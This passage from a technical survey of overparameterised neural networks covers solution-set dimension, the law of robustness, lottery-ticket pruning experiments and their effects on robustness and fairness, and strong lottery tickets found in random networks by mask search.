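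The upper figure follows from counting parameters. Ten of the learner's units copy the target's units, which fixes 1,020 parameters. The other 990 units get output weights of zero, which fixes 990 more. The remaining 99,990 parameters can take any value, because they belong to units that contribute nothing to the output. Unlimited data also determines the output on every input, so every solution in this set computes the same function. A constraint on the outputs is therefore met by all of these solutions or by none. They differ only through the parameter and computational redundancy described in the previous section.

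Adding a constraint on the weights can greatly increase the intrinsic dimension. It rises to the full 102,000 if we keep only the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is partly an artefact of the definition, because a random flat surface of lower dimension can always miss a bounded set. Araya and colleagues suggest variants of the definition that allow a small probability of missing the set. If we instead minimise the size of the products of the weights along each path from input to output, the idle units stay free and the original bounds still hold. For deep ReLU networks, they could prove only an upper bound, because a matching lower bound requires knowing exactly which weight changes leave the network's function the same.

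### Paths between separately trained networks

Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, gives a formula for the dimension of the solution set but warns that the set, however large, may consist of separate pieces. Experiments suggest that only small increases in loss separate any such pieces. Cooper cites several groups that trained the same network twice, reached two different solutions and could often build a path between them along which the loss rose only slightly.

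Proofs that the solution set is connected need stronger assumptions. Several groups have shown, in various settings, that when a network's layers have more units than there are training examples, all the weight settings with loss below a given value form one connected region. With 50,000 examples, this assumption requires more than 50,000 units per layer, which is wider than the networks in ordinary use.

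Two networks joined by a low-loss path may still compute the same function. Gradually rescaling a ReLU unit, for instance, traces a path along which neither the loss nor the function changes. To find out whether networks along a path produce different outputs, one would have to test them on inputs outside the training data.

A larger solution set is also not necessarily much easier to find. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The output is an average of squares, so, like a vector's length, it stays the same under rotation, and rotating the hidden units' weights into one another gives a continuous set of solutions. Yet adding units beyond the number in the target network shortened the long plateau at the start of training only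 by a modest constant factor. Training ended at the solution closest to where it had started.

Cooper (2020) finds that deep networks with smooth units also have large families of weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero but the network does not fit the data. For some of these families, no theorem known at the time ruled out gradient descent getting stuck there.

### The price of a smooth fit

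Robustness restricts a network between its training examples as well as on them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, worked out how many parameters this requires. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produces it. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

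Suppose a network with d parameters fits n noisy examples, each with D input features, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Their law states that, up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ constant × √(nD/d).

The constant depends on the noise level and on how far the error falls below it. Fitting the data alone takes about n parameters, but also keeping L near 1 takes about nD. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a network would need about 60,000 parameters to fit the data and 47 million to also keep L near 1. With only 60,000 parameters, L would be on the order of √784 = 28.

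The proof starts with labels that are coin flips between +1 and −1 and a single function fixed before seeing the data. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every random input, so either the share of inputs where it is close to +1 or the share where it is close to −1 must be smaller than about exp(−D/L²). Both labels occur often, so the probability that the function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nD/L²). A network with d parameters can produce about exp(d) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is then at most exp(d − nD/L²), which is tiny unless d is at least nD/L².

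The argument assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant over the data distribution. This holds for bell-shaped distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the law also covers mixtures of distributions that have it. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise the network might be able to represent a smooth function that fits them exactly. The weights must also not be astronomically large, because Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can otherwise fail for networks of three or more layers.

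They also show that the law is close to the best possible. If the inputs are well separated, we can place a smooth bump of the right height on each one and add up the bumps. This function fits every example, has an L that does not grow with n or D, and takes n(D + 1) numbers to specify. The law still applies if we train a small network to imitate a large robust one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

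Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, but called the comparison highly speculative. In the experiments, accuracy on deliberately altered digits rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced the pixel count with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts between 1 million and 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experiments than the 60,000 predicted by assuming one parameter per example, but the wide range of effective dimensions makes it a weak test. The experiments also measured accuracy on new digits and defined a small change differently, whereas the law concerns training error and L.

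The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption and allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The guaranteed minimum for L then falls to the order of √(n/d), so about n parameters might be enough. The paper also proves that L must grow at least as fast as n to the power 1/D, however large the network is, but this limit matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in D.

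The two papers give different estimates of how many parameters ImageNet requires. Bubeck and Sellke estimate at least 10 billion to 100 billion for good robust models, and suggest that robust models had fallen short because they were about a hundred times too small. Wu and colleagues argue that 10 million to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly, and that 1 million can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Neither group measured L for these networks, and "robust" may mean different things in the two estimates. The CIFAR-10 figure is 20 parameters per picture, so it could agree with the original law if the pictures have an effective dimension of about 20.

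*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the assumptions one at a time. The rate √(nD/d) still holds when successive examples have limited dependence on one another, and when a network has several outputs, provided L combines them suitably. For mixtures of different kinds of input, the average degree of isoperimetry can replace the worst. The paper also extends the law to inputs whose smooth functions vary more than isoperimetry allows, but only for networks with fewer than about 16 parameters per example, which excludes any network big enough to fit 784-dimensional inputs smoothly.

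Peter also gives explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For 60,000 examples with 784 features and one parameter per example, the guaranteed minimum for L is below 0.03 if we set the isoperimetry constant to 1, while the rough version of the law suggests 28. The proven inequality therefore rules out very little at the scale of MNIST, and the comparison with experiments depends only on the growth rate.

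Having enough parameters does not ensure a smooth fit either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simple kinds of model. One approached the law's limit once it had about nD parameters. The other, which trains only the output weights on top of fixed random units, remained sensitive to small changes in its input at every size.

### Parameters and tokens in language models

The premise that parameters outnumber equations holds for many image classifiers, but it often fails for language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). During training it predicts nearly every token, so counting even one equation per token gives about 150 equations per parameter.

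An exact fit would be impossible even for a much larger model. The same opening words often have different continuations in different documents, and no model can give each continuation a probability of 1. Even without such conflicts, the usual loss reaches zero only when the correct token has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights can produce. Cooper's zero-loss surface is therefore empty. A large set of weights may still have a loss close to the best achievable, and the thresholds of Larsen and colleagues apply to sets of that kind, but the dimension formula no longer gives the set's size.

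Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, imposes far fewer constraints. Suppose developers fine-tune the same model on 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each. The model has more than a million parameters for each of these 200,000 tokens. Even if the examples fixed the probability of every entry in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at each position, they would impose only 30 billion equations, so the solution set would still have more than 200 billion dimensions. The formula still holds only if the equations are independent and have a solution, and two different answers to the same prompt would again conflict.

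This surplus exists only if the fine-tuning examples are the only constraints. Developers also want the model to keep what it learned in pretraining, which limits how much the loss may rise on trillions of pretraining tokens. These limits can remove most of the solution set's volume without reducing its dimension. The parameter count does not determine how much volume is left, or how densely good settings surround the pretrained weights.

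## The lottery ticket hypothesis and its pruning experiments

Another way to find out how many parameters a network needs is to prune it, which means setting chosen weights to zero, keeping them there, and measuring the effect. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without lowering its accuracy. Training only the remaining weights from the start would take less computation, but researchers who tried this usually got a less accurate network, and the lottery ticket hypothesis came from a search for exceptions.

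### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, searched with a procedure that later work calls iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network has the desired size, then train it one last time.

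Suppose a network has five weights that start at (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2) and end training at (0.9, −0.1, −0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The second weight ends closest to zero, so the procedure deletes it and resets the other four to their starting values. The next round starts from (0.3, 0, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2). The procedure uses the trained values only to choose which weights to keep.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so 0.8^r of the original weights remain after r rounds. Three rounds leave 51.2%, seven leave 21.0% and fifteen leave 3.5%. Removing 20% per round is still typical, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). The procedure takes a lot of computation, because reaching 3.5% requires fifteen complete training runs before the final one. Frankle and Carbin also tried doing all the pruning in a single round. This worked too, but repeated rounds found smaller networks that matched the original.

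### The original experiments

The smallest network in the study was Lenet, which has 266,000 weights and classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. Pruning improved it at first. With 21.1% of its weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was 0.3 percentage points more accurate on new digits. Its learning speed and accuracy didn't fall back to those of the full network until only 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, were left.

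As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values. The control networks became less accurate than the full network when 21.1% of the weights remained, while networks with their original starting values stayed as accurate as the full network down to 2.9%. At 21%, the network with its original values learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The choice of connections therefore does not fully explain the result.

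Both versions still reached 100% accuracy on the training images whenever at least 5% of the weights remained. The original starting values were therefore not necessary for a fit to exist or for training to find one, but they made training faster and improved accuracy on new digits. Even with 2% of the weights, about 5,300, the pruned networks fitted nearly every training image. They could do this with fewer than one weight for every ten images because a correct label does not require an exact output and images of the same digit have much in common.

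Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks of 1.7 to 4.3 million weights. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) At their best sizes, the pruned networks learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full ones and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Fresh starting values did less harm than in the earlier experiment. With them, two of the three networks at first kept or improved their accuracy as pruning went on, so the choice of connections seems to have helped by itself.

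The results were less clear for two deeper networks, VGG-19 with 20 million weights and a residual network with 271,000. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the procedure did no better than the control. For VGG-19, it worked after Frankle and Carbin added warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. The pruned network then matched the full one with as little as 1.5% of its weights. For the residual network, they found no settings that worked at 0.1, even with warmup, and had to use a lower learning rate. They did not test the procedure on ImageNet because training a network 15 or more times on a dataset that large required too much computation.

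### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis generalises from these results. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let m be a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each to delete. Suppose the full network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest held-out loss after j steps, with accuracy a on new data. The hypothesis states that some mask m keeps only a small fraction of the weights and yet gives a network that, trained from the surviving part of θ₀, has

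j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a,

where j′ and a′ are its own number of steps and accuracy. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

The lottery ticket hypothesis claims that a winning ticket exists, so one successful mask proves it for a given network, but a failed search does not refute it. Lenet has 2^266,000 possible masks, and iterative magnitude pruning tries only one at each size. The definition of a winning ticket covers only training speed and average accuracy, so a ticket may differ from the full network in any other respect.

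The lottery ticket conjecture is the causal claim that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork inside the large one, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin called this an "untested conjecture". Their experiments are also compatible with another explanation, in which training uses all the weights but leaves most of them small. Distinguishing the two explanations would require intervening in the training of the full network.

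### Resetting to an early step

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) investigated why the procedure failed in larger networks. They pruned LeNet to 3.5% of its weights, ResNet-20 to 16.8% and VGG-16 to 1.5%. They compared each pruned network with two controls of the same size, one with randomly chosen connections and one with the procedure's connections but different starting values. The table gives the accuracy on new images, in per cent, when the surviving weights return to their values from before training.

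| Network and data | Full network | Iterative pruning or one-round version | Random connections | Fresh starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 |

Only LeNet has a winning ticket here. In the other networks the original starting values gave almost no advantage over fresh ones.

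Their explanation concerns chance during training. Each step of gradient descent normally uses a small random batch of examples, and images are often randomly shifted or flipped, so two runs from the same starting weights can end with different weights. To measure the effect, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network with different random choices, then blended their final weights in varying proportions. They called the network stable if no blend's error was more than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

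In the two-weight model from earlier, where every pair with a product of 1 fits perfectly, averaging two solutions can give a pair that doesn't fit perfectly. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both solutions, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56.

All the full networks except LeNet were unstable at the start, and their blends did no better than guessing. ResNet-20 became stable 3% of the way through training, and ResNet-50 became stable at 20%. Heavily pruned networks matched the full ones only when they were stable too. This suggested resetting the surviving weights to their values at an early step instead of at the beginning. With this reset, the pruned ResNet-20 became stable after 0.8% of training and the pruned ResNet-50 after 5.5%, and each began to match its full network at about the same point. The evidence is correlational and is strongest at high levels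 of pruning.

Resetting weights to their values from early in training extends the finding to ImageNet but supports a weaker claim. The weights at step 500 are no longer random, because the full network has already trained them, so Frankle and colleagues called these subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets". In larger networks, their results support the claim that a small subnetwork can finish training on its own, but not that it could have trained alone from the start.

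They also measured how much random pruning the networks could tolerate. VGG-16 matched its full accuracy with a random 16.8% of its 14.7 million weights, or about 2.5 million. Below that size, only the connections chosen by the pruning procedure matched full accuracy, and below 1.2% those failed too. ResNet-20 has only 274,000 weights, and random pruning began to lower its accuracy once 20% of them were removed. How much pruning a network can tolerate therefore depends on how oversized it was, and a high pruning percentage is impressive only if random pruning to the same size fails.

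### Tickets relearn the dense solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that tickets mostly return to a solution the dense network had already reached. They pruned a trained network, reset the remaining weights, retrained them five times with different random choices, and compared the results with the original pruned network. The argument from abundance would have good evidence if a large network contained many winning tickets that each learned the task in its own way.

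After 80% of a ResNet-50's weights were deleted, the remaining connections were trained again, either from their weights at an early training step (the lottery ticket) or from fresh random weights. The ticket ended more than five times closer to the original pruned network than the randomly restarted network did. Blending the ticket's final weights with those of the original pruned network led through no barrier of higher loss, but blending the randomly restarted network's weights with them did. Tickets disagreed with the original pruned network's predictions on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for networks restarted from random weights.

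Averaging the predictions of several networks helps most when they make different mistakes, so the gain in accuracy is another measure of how much the networks differ. Averaging five tickets raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Evci and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights and then pruned them. These were about as accurate individually as the tickets, but averaging them added 2.2 points. The five tickets are therefore nearly the same solution. This also explains why resetting to an early step works, since by then the network is already on course for that solution.

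### What a ticket preserves

A mask could work because it picks out particular connections, or only because it leaves a suitable number in each layer. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) tested these explanations on methods that choose the connections before any training, which would avoid training the full network. Randomly rearranging the kept weights within each layer did not change the final accuracy. Masks drawn at random, with a sensible number of weights per layer and no use of the data, did as well or better.

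*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) argues that such methods fail because they score each weight separately. For example, if two units do the same job, deleting either one does little harm, so both get low scores, but deleting both does a lot. The paper's method trains the full network briefly and then freezes its weights. It gives each weight a probability of being kept and adjusts all the probabilities together so that the sparse network's outputs stay close to those of the full one. The most probable weights form the ticket, which then continues training. Unlike tickets from the earlier methods, this one becomes less accurate if its mask is shuffled.

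The new method reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 0.7% of ResNet-20's weights after a 7.9-minute search, while iterative pruning with early resetting reached 68.3% after 95.2 minutes. With 1.44% of the weights, iterative pruning was slightly more accurate (80.9% to 80.3%), but it needed 3,058 passes through the training data, compared with 320 for the new method. The new method is a better way to find very small networks, but these networks are not winning tickets in the original sense, because a full ResNet-20 reaches about 92%. Arora and Teuscher report that the method has a clear advantage over iterative pruning only at such small sizes.

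Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) asked what a ticket preserves inside the network in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". A hidden unit can detect the first clause by responding positively to A, B, C and D. The networks are simple enough that researchers can see which units carry such a pattern for which clauses, before and after training.

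In one experiment, the ticket was the more important half of the weights in a trained 512-weight layer, reset to their initial values. It was compared with a random half of the same layer and with a narrower dense layer that also had 256 weights. The narrow layer reached 70.7% accuracy, the random half 73.6%, the ticket 76.7% and the full layer 77.1%. Spreading 256 weights over more units accounted for nearly half of the full layer's advantage over the narrow one, and choosing the right connections accounted for most of the rest.

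Before retraining, the ticket and the random half had the same number of near-complete patterns, but the ticket had more of them in the places where its final patterns would form. In the ticket, 69% of those places were already at most one sign away from the finished pattern, compared with 55% in the random half. About half of the full network's patterns reappeared on the same unit after retraining, and a consistently larger share reappeared somewhere in the network. In one case, training moved a pattern away from a unit that would otherwise have had to carry four patterns.

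A family of patterns therefore survives, along with a set of places near which they can form, and the particular units matter less. This is an example of computational redundancy. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that they have explained tickets only for small networks that compute logical formulas.

Few practitioners use lottery tickets to reduce training compute. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge that the hypothesis broadly holds but has not led to a practical method. Finding a ticket requires training the full network first, success depends on training settings, and modern hardware may run little faster when zeros are scattered through the weights. They report that Frankle himself no longer recommends research on lottery tickets, although he thinks the original paper still has lessons for how to do the science.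 They base their judgement that the hypothesis holds partly on proofs about random subnetworks that need no training, so it does not settle whether pruning can find trainable tickets at the very start of training in large networks.

### Unnecessary after training, useful during it

Pruning shows that many weights are unnecessary once training is over, since a network with most weights at zero can be as accurate on average as the full network. The deleted weights may still have helped gradient descent reach the solution during training, and in iterative pruning they also helped to identify which connections to keep.

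Evci and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments support this. With the same 20% of connections, the ticket reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while networks with fresh starting weights reached 71.2%. The ticket's advantage came from an early period in which the full network trained all its weights. Another method, RigL, starts with a random 20% of the connections and regularly swaps the weakest for new ones where the gradient is large. It reached 74.4%, compared with about 70.6% for a sparse network whose connections stayed fixed. RigL never uses more weights at once than the fixed network, but it can try many more over the course of training.

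Sparse networks are hard to train partly because their starting weights are too small. If a unit keeps two of its 100 inputs but its weights start at the size suited to 100, it passes on a very weak signal. Evci and colleagues adjusted the starting weights for the number of remaining inputs in a digit classifier with 98% of its weights deleted, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 90%. The same correction made no difference to the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which has other ways of keeping signals at a workable size. Weak signals don't explain why lottery tickets succeed either, since tickets start with similarly weak gradients.

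Some weights seem unnecessary throughout training. VGG-16 could lose five sixths of its weights at random, and Frankle and Carbin confirmed a finding by Liu, Sun and colleagues that VGG-19 networks pruned by up to 80% can match the original when trained from fresh starting values. The full network also does not need to be trained repeatedly. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports better accuracy from deleting weights gradually during a single run. This keeps the extra weights in place early in training, when experiments with early resetting suggest they matter most.

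### Robustness and rare groups after pruning

A pruned network that is as accurate as the original may still be able to satisfy fewer added constraints. In the three-weight linear model from the first section, deleting the third weight leaves (1, 2, 0) as the only exact fit. Suppose we also require an output of 3 on the input (0, 0, 1). The full model can meet this requirement with the weights (−2, −1, 3), which still fit both examples, but the pruned model can't, because it always outputs 0 on that input.

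Experiments on robustness also show that smaller networks have less room for added constraints. The usual way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training, which trains it on pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) found it extremely difficult to train small networks this way from scratch, even with their original starting weights. Pruning a larger network during adversarial training worked much better, because the network gets the added constraint while it still has spare weights.

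*Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (2020) traced the failure to network size. It reproduced the problem in a network with two convolutional layers, which put every digit in the same class and got about 11% right after losing 80% of its weights. In the larger VGG-16, robust winning tickets reappeared. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) also found robust tickets but concluded that they need more capacity than ordinary ones. This is qualitatively consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it.

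*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes conflicting results on how pruning affects robustness and notes that the studies pruned in different ways. Some deleted individual weights anywhere in the network, while others deleted whole filters, the small blocks of weights that a convolutional network applies across an image. In one reviewed study, networks that kept their trained weights after pruning and continued training became more robust than winning tickets did. The safest reading is that pruning can preserve robustness if the original network is large enough and robustness is part of the training, but that a ticket found for accuracy alone may not be robust.

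Average accuracy can also hide harm to small groups. Suppose a test set of 10,000 pictures contains 200 of a rare kind, and pruning raises the error rate on those from 10% to 40%. The 60 extra mistakes raise the overall error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and 60 fewer mistakes on the other 9,800 pictures would cancel that increase. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) observed that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a narrow subset of the pictures.

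*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found the same problem in speech recognition. After the first stage of pruning, the overall rate of wrongly transcribed words fell to 98% of its original level. The rate for Black speakers, already the highest of any ethnic group, rose to 103% of its original level. Further pruning widened the gap between genders and left the gap between social classes about the same. The oldest speakers started with the highest error rate of any age group, and the gap between age groups narrowed only because recognition worsened more slowly for them than for everyone else.

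## Solutions found by selection instead of training

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well with its weights still at their random starting values. Iterative magnitude pruning, by contrast, chooses which weights to keep and then trains them. Strong tickets are the clearest case of the argument from abundance, because the solution must already be in the network before any learning starts.

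### Searching for a mask

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give a short argument that such tickets should exist. Let q be the probability that one particular subnetwork has random weights close enough to those of a good trained network. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none of them is close enough is about

(1 − q)^S.

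If each subnetwork has a one-in-a-million chance q of working and there are S = 10 million subnetworks, the chance that none works, (1 − q)^S, is about 0.00005. The real q is far smaller, but a network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks, so S grows very quickly with width. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent draws, although they share most of their weights, so it offers intuition rather than proof.

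Nobody can try 2^N masks. Ramanujan and colleagues search for a good one with a method they call edge-popup:

1. Give every weight a random value that never changes, and a score that does.
2. In each layer, use only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30%, and treat the others as zero.
3. Run a batch of examples and work out how the loss would change if the input to each unit rose slightly.
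4. Raise the score of every weight whose contribution pushes its unit in the direction that lowers the loss, and lower the other scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 also covers the weights that are currently out of use, so a weight can return later. The new score is

s − α · g · z · w,

where w is the fixed weight, z is the output of the unit that feeds it, g is the rate at which the loss rises with the receiving unit's input, and α is the learning rate. Suppose w is −0.5, z is 2 and g is 0.3. The weight contributes −1 to a unit whose input ought to fall, so its score rises by 0.3α. Edge-popup is therefore still a form of gradient descent, but it adjusts the scores and leaves the weights alone.

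The table compares trained networks with masked random ones on ImageNet. Each random network keeps 30% of its weights.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, random with a mask | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random with a mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

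The masked Wide ResNet-50 is as accurate as a trained network of about its own size, but almost five points less accurate than the same Wide ResNet-50 after ordinary training. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of ImageNet, on which networks of practical size are less overparameterised. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, a wide enough random network contained a subnetwork as accurate as the fully trained network.

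Two of their results support the idea that the number of candidate subnetworks matters. Accuracy rose when they widened the random network but kept the number of selected weights constant. Accuracy was also best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest. For example, there are 252 ways to keep five weights out of ten but only ten ways to keep one.

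Accuracy also depends on how the random weights are drawn. The figures in the table come from networks in which every weight in a layer has the same size and only its sign is random. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the masked Wide ResNet-50 reached only 68.0% accuracy.

Transformers can also contain useful subnetworks of this kind. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built all the layers of a translation model from a single random weight matrix, with a different mask for each layer. With a pretrained layer for turning words into numbers, these models reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two standard translation tests. When that layer was random too, they reached roughly 85% and 63%.

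### Building one weight out of several random ones

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that strong tickets exist. It shows that, given a small target network whose weights are not too large, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork whose outputs stay within a chosen error ε of the target's. This holds for every input up to a given length, not only for the training examples.

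Their proof finds a close random match for each target weight separately, which takes many candidates. A random number between −1 and 1 has about one chance in 1,000 of landing within 0.001 of a given target, so 1,000 such numbers give only a 63% chance of a match.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, need far fewer numbers because they add several together. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, and the random weights available are

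−0.62, 0.81, 0.18, −0.45 and 0.93.

No single number is close, since the nearest is 0.18. The best pair is 0.81 and −0.45, which add up to 0.36. Three of the numbers give the target exactly:

0.81 + 0.18 − 0.62 = 0.37.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of five units, each of which multiplies the input by a fixed number. Deleting the units with −0.45 and 0.93 leaves three units whose numbers sum to 0.37, so the network now multiplies its input by 0.37.

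Five numbers have 32 subsets, counting the empty one. A sixth number doubles this to 64, because each old subset can either include it or leave it out. Fifteen random numbers have 32,768 subsets, and on average about 16 of them add up to within 0.001 of 0.37. Matching ten times more precisely takes only three or four more numbers. In general, the number of random weights needed for some subset to add up to within ε of a target grows with log(1/ε), whereas matching each target with a single weight takes about 1/ε weights. Lueker proved that if the number of random values is at least a constant times log(2/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 has a subset whose sum is within ε of it.

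Because a ReLU blocks negative values, Pensia and colleagues handle positive and negative inputs separately, using the identity

wx = max(0, wx) − max(0, −wx).

They build each target weight from a small group of hidden units. A unit with input weight a and output weight b multiplies the inputs that activate it by a × b, so these products replace the numbers in the example. The random network has twice as many layers as the target because of these extra hidden units.

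For a target network of width d and depth l, the random network needs a width of about

constant × d × log(dl/ε),

if ε is also the acceptable probability of failure. For a target with 100 units per layer, five layers and an ε of 0.01, this is on the order of a thousand units per layer, apart from the constant. The general bound that Pensia and colleagues attribute to Malach and colleagues grows like d⁵l²/ε², which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the same target.

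Pensia and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic factor is close to the minimum for networks with two layers. The reason is roughly that a target with d² weights, each taking one of 1/ε distinguishable values, could be any of (1/ε)^(d²) networks, while a random network with N weights has only 2^N masks. So N must be at least d² × log₂(1/ε), which is about ten random weights for each target weight at a precision of 0.001.

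The method's power depends on deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that deleting whole units is no better than training only the output weights on top of fixed random units. Such networks can need exponentially many units, or exponentially large weights, to approximate a single ReLU unit.

The theorem by Pensia and colleagues implies that a single large random network very probably contains close copies of all target networks of a given shape. If one of those targets is accurate, robust and fair, the random network very probably contains a copy that is almost as good, even on new inputs of the permitted length. But the theorem doesn't establish whether such a target exists, and if no network of the target's size meets all the demands, it gives no reason to expect a subnetwork that does.

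### Why good masks are hard to find

A computer can check all 32 subsets of five numbers, but 50 numbers have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. Finding the subset whose sum is closest to a target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Malach and colleagues conclude that finding the best mask of a random network is similarly hard. A method that always found it would also find the best small trained network, and under standard assumptions no efficient method can do that for every dataset.

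Such results concern the worst case, and edge-popup often works on real images. But the user must decide in advance what share of the weights to keep in each layer, and the existence proofs give no rule for choosing. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) examine this weakness in *Double-Scoring*. Even a network with three weight matrices and 950 weights has more than 18 million combinations of shares. In their small test, the result varied greatly between combinations.

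The remedy gives each layer a set of dummy scores, one for each real weight. The method ranks real and dummy scores together, keeps the top half, and discards any dummies in it. A layer with four weights has eight scores, so if three real weights and one dummy make the top four, the layer keeps three of its weights. It could keep any number from none to all four, so the search determines how many weights to keep as well as which ones.

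On small pictures of clothing, with networks of three hidden layers, this method reached 78.0% accuracy after removing 90% of the random weights. Edge-popup reached 77.7%, so the two are practically equal at that level. The new method's main reported advantage comes from runs in which it kept more weights than edge-popup. Its clearer benefit is that the user doesn't have to search over layers.

The same experiment included masks from iterative magnitude pruning. With 90% of the weights removed and the rest reset to their original random values, these networks reached 64.2% accuracy without further training, compared with 8.9% for a random mask. The choice of connections alone can therefore provide a good part of a solution, at least in this small network.

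*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a gate on each weight. During the search, the gate can take any value from 0 to 1, with some random noise, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes many of them to zero. At the end, each weight is either kept or removed. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights reached 88% accuracy using 9.5% of them, while edge-popup needed 50% for the same accuracy.

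The untrained vision transformers did less well. One, Swin-T, reached 80%, compared with about 87% for a trained version. Better search methods have made strong tickets much sparser, but they still fall short of ordinary training on the harder cases.

### One random network, many tasks

Since one random network contains many solutions, it can perform many tasks with a separate mask for each. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Supermasks in Superposition* with tasks that arrive one after another. Training a network's weights on a new task usually damages its performance on the old ones. Here the weights never change, so learning a new mask cannot affect the earlier ones. Finding a mask takes about as much computation as training the weights would.

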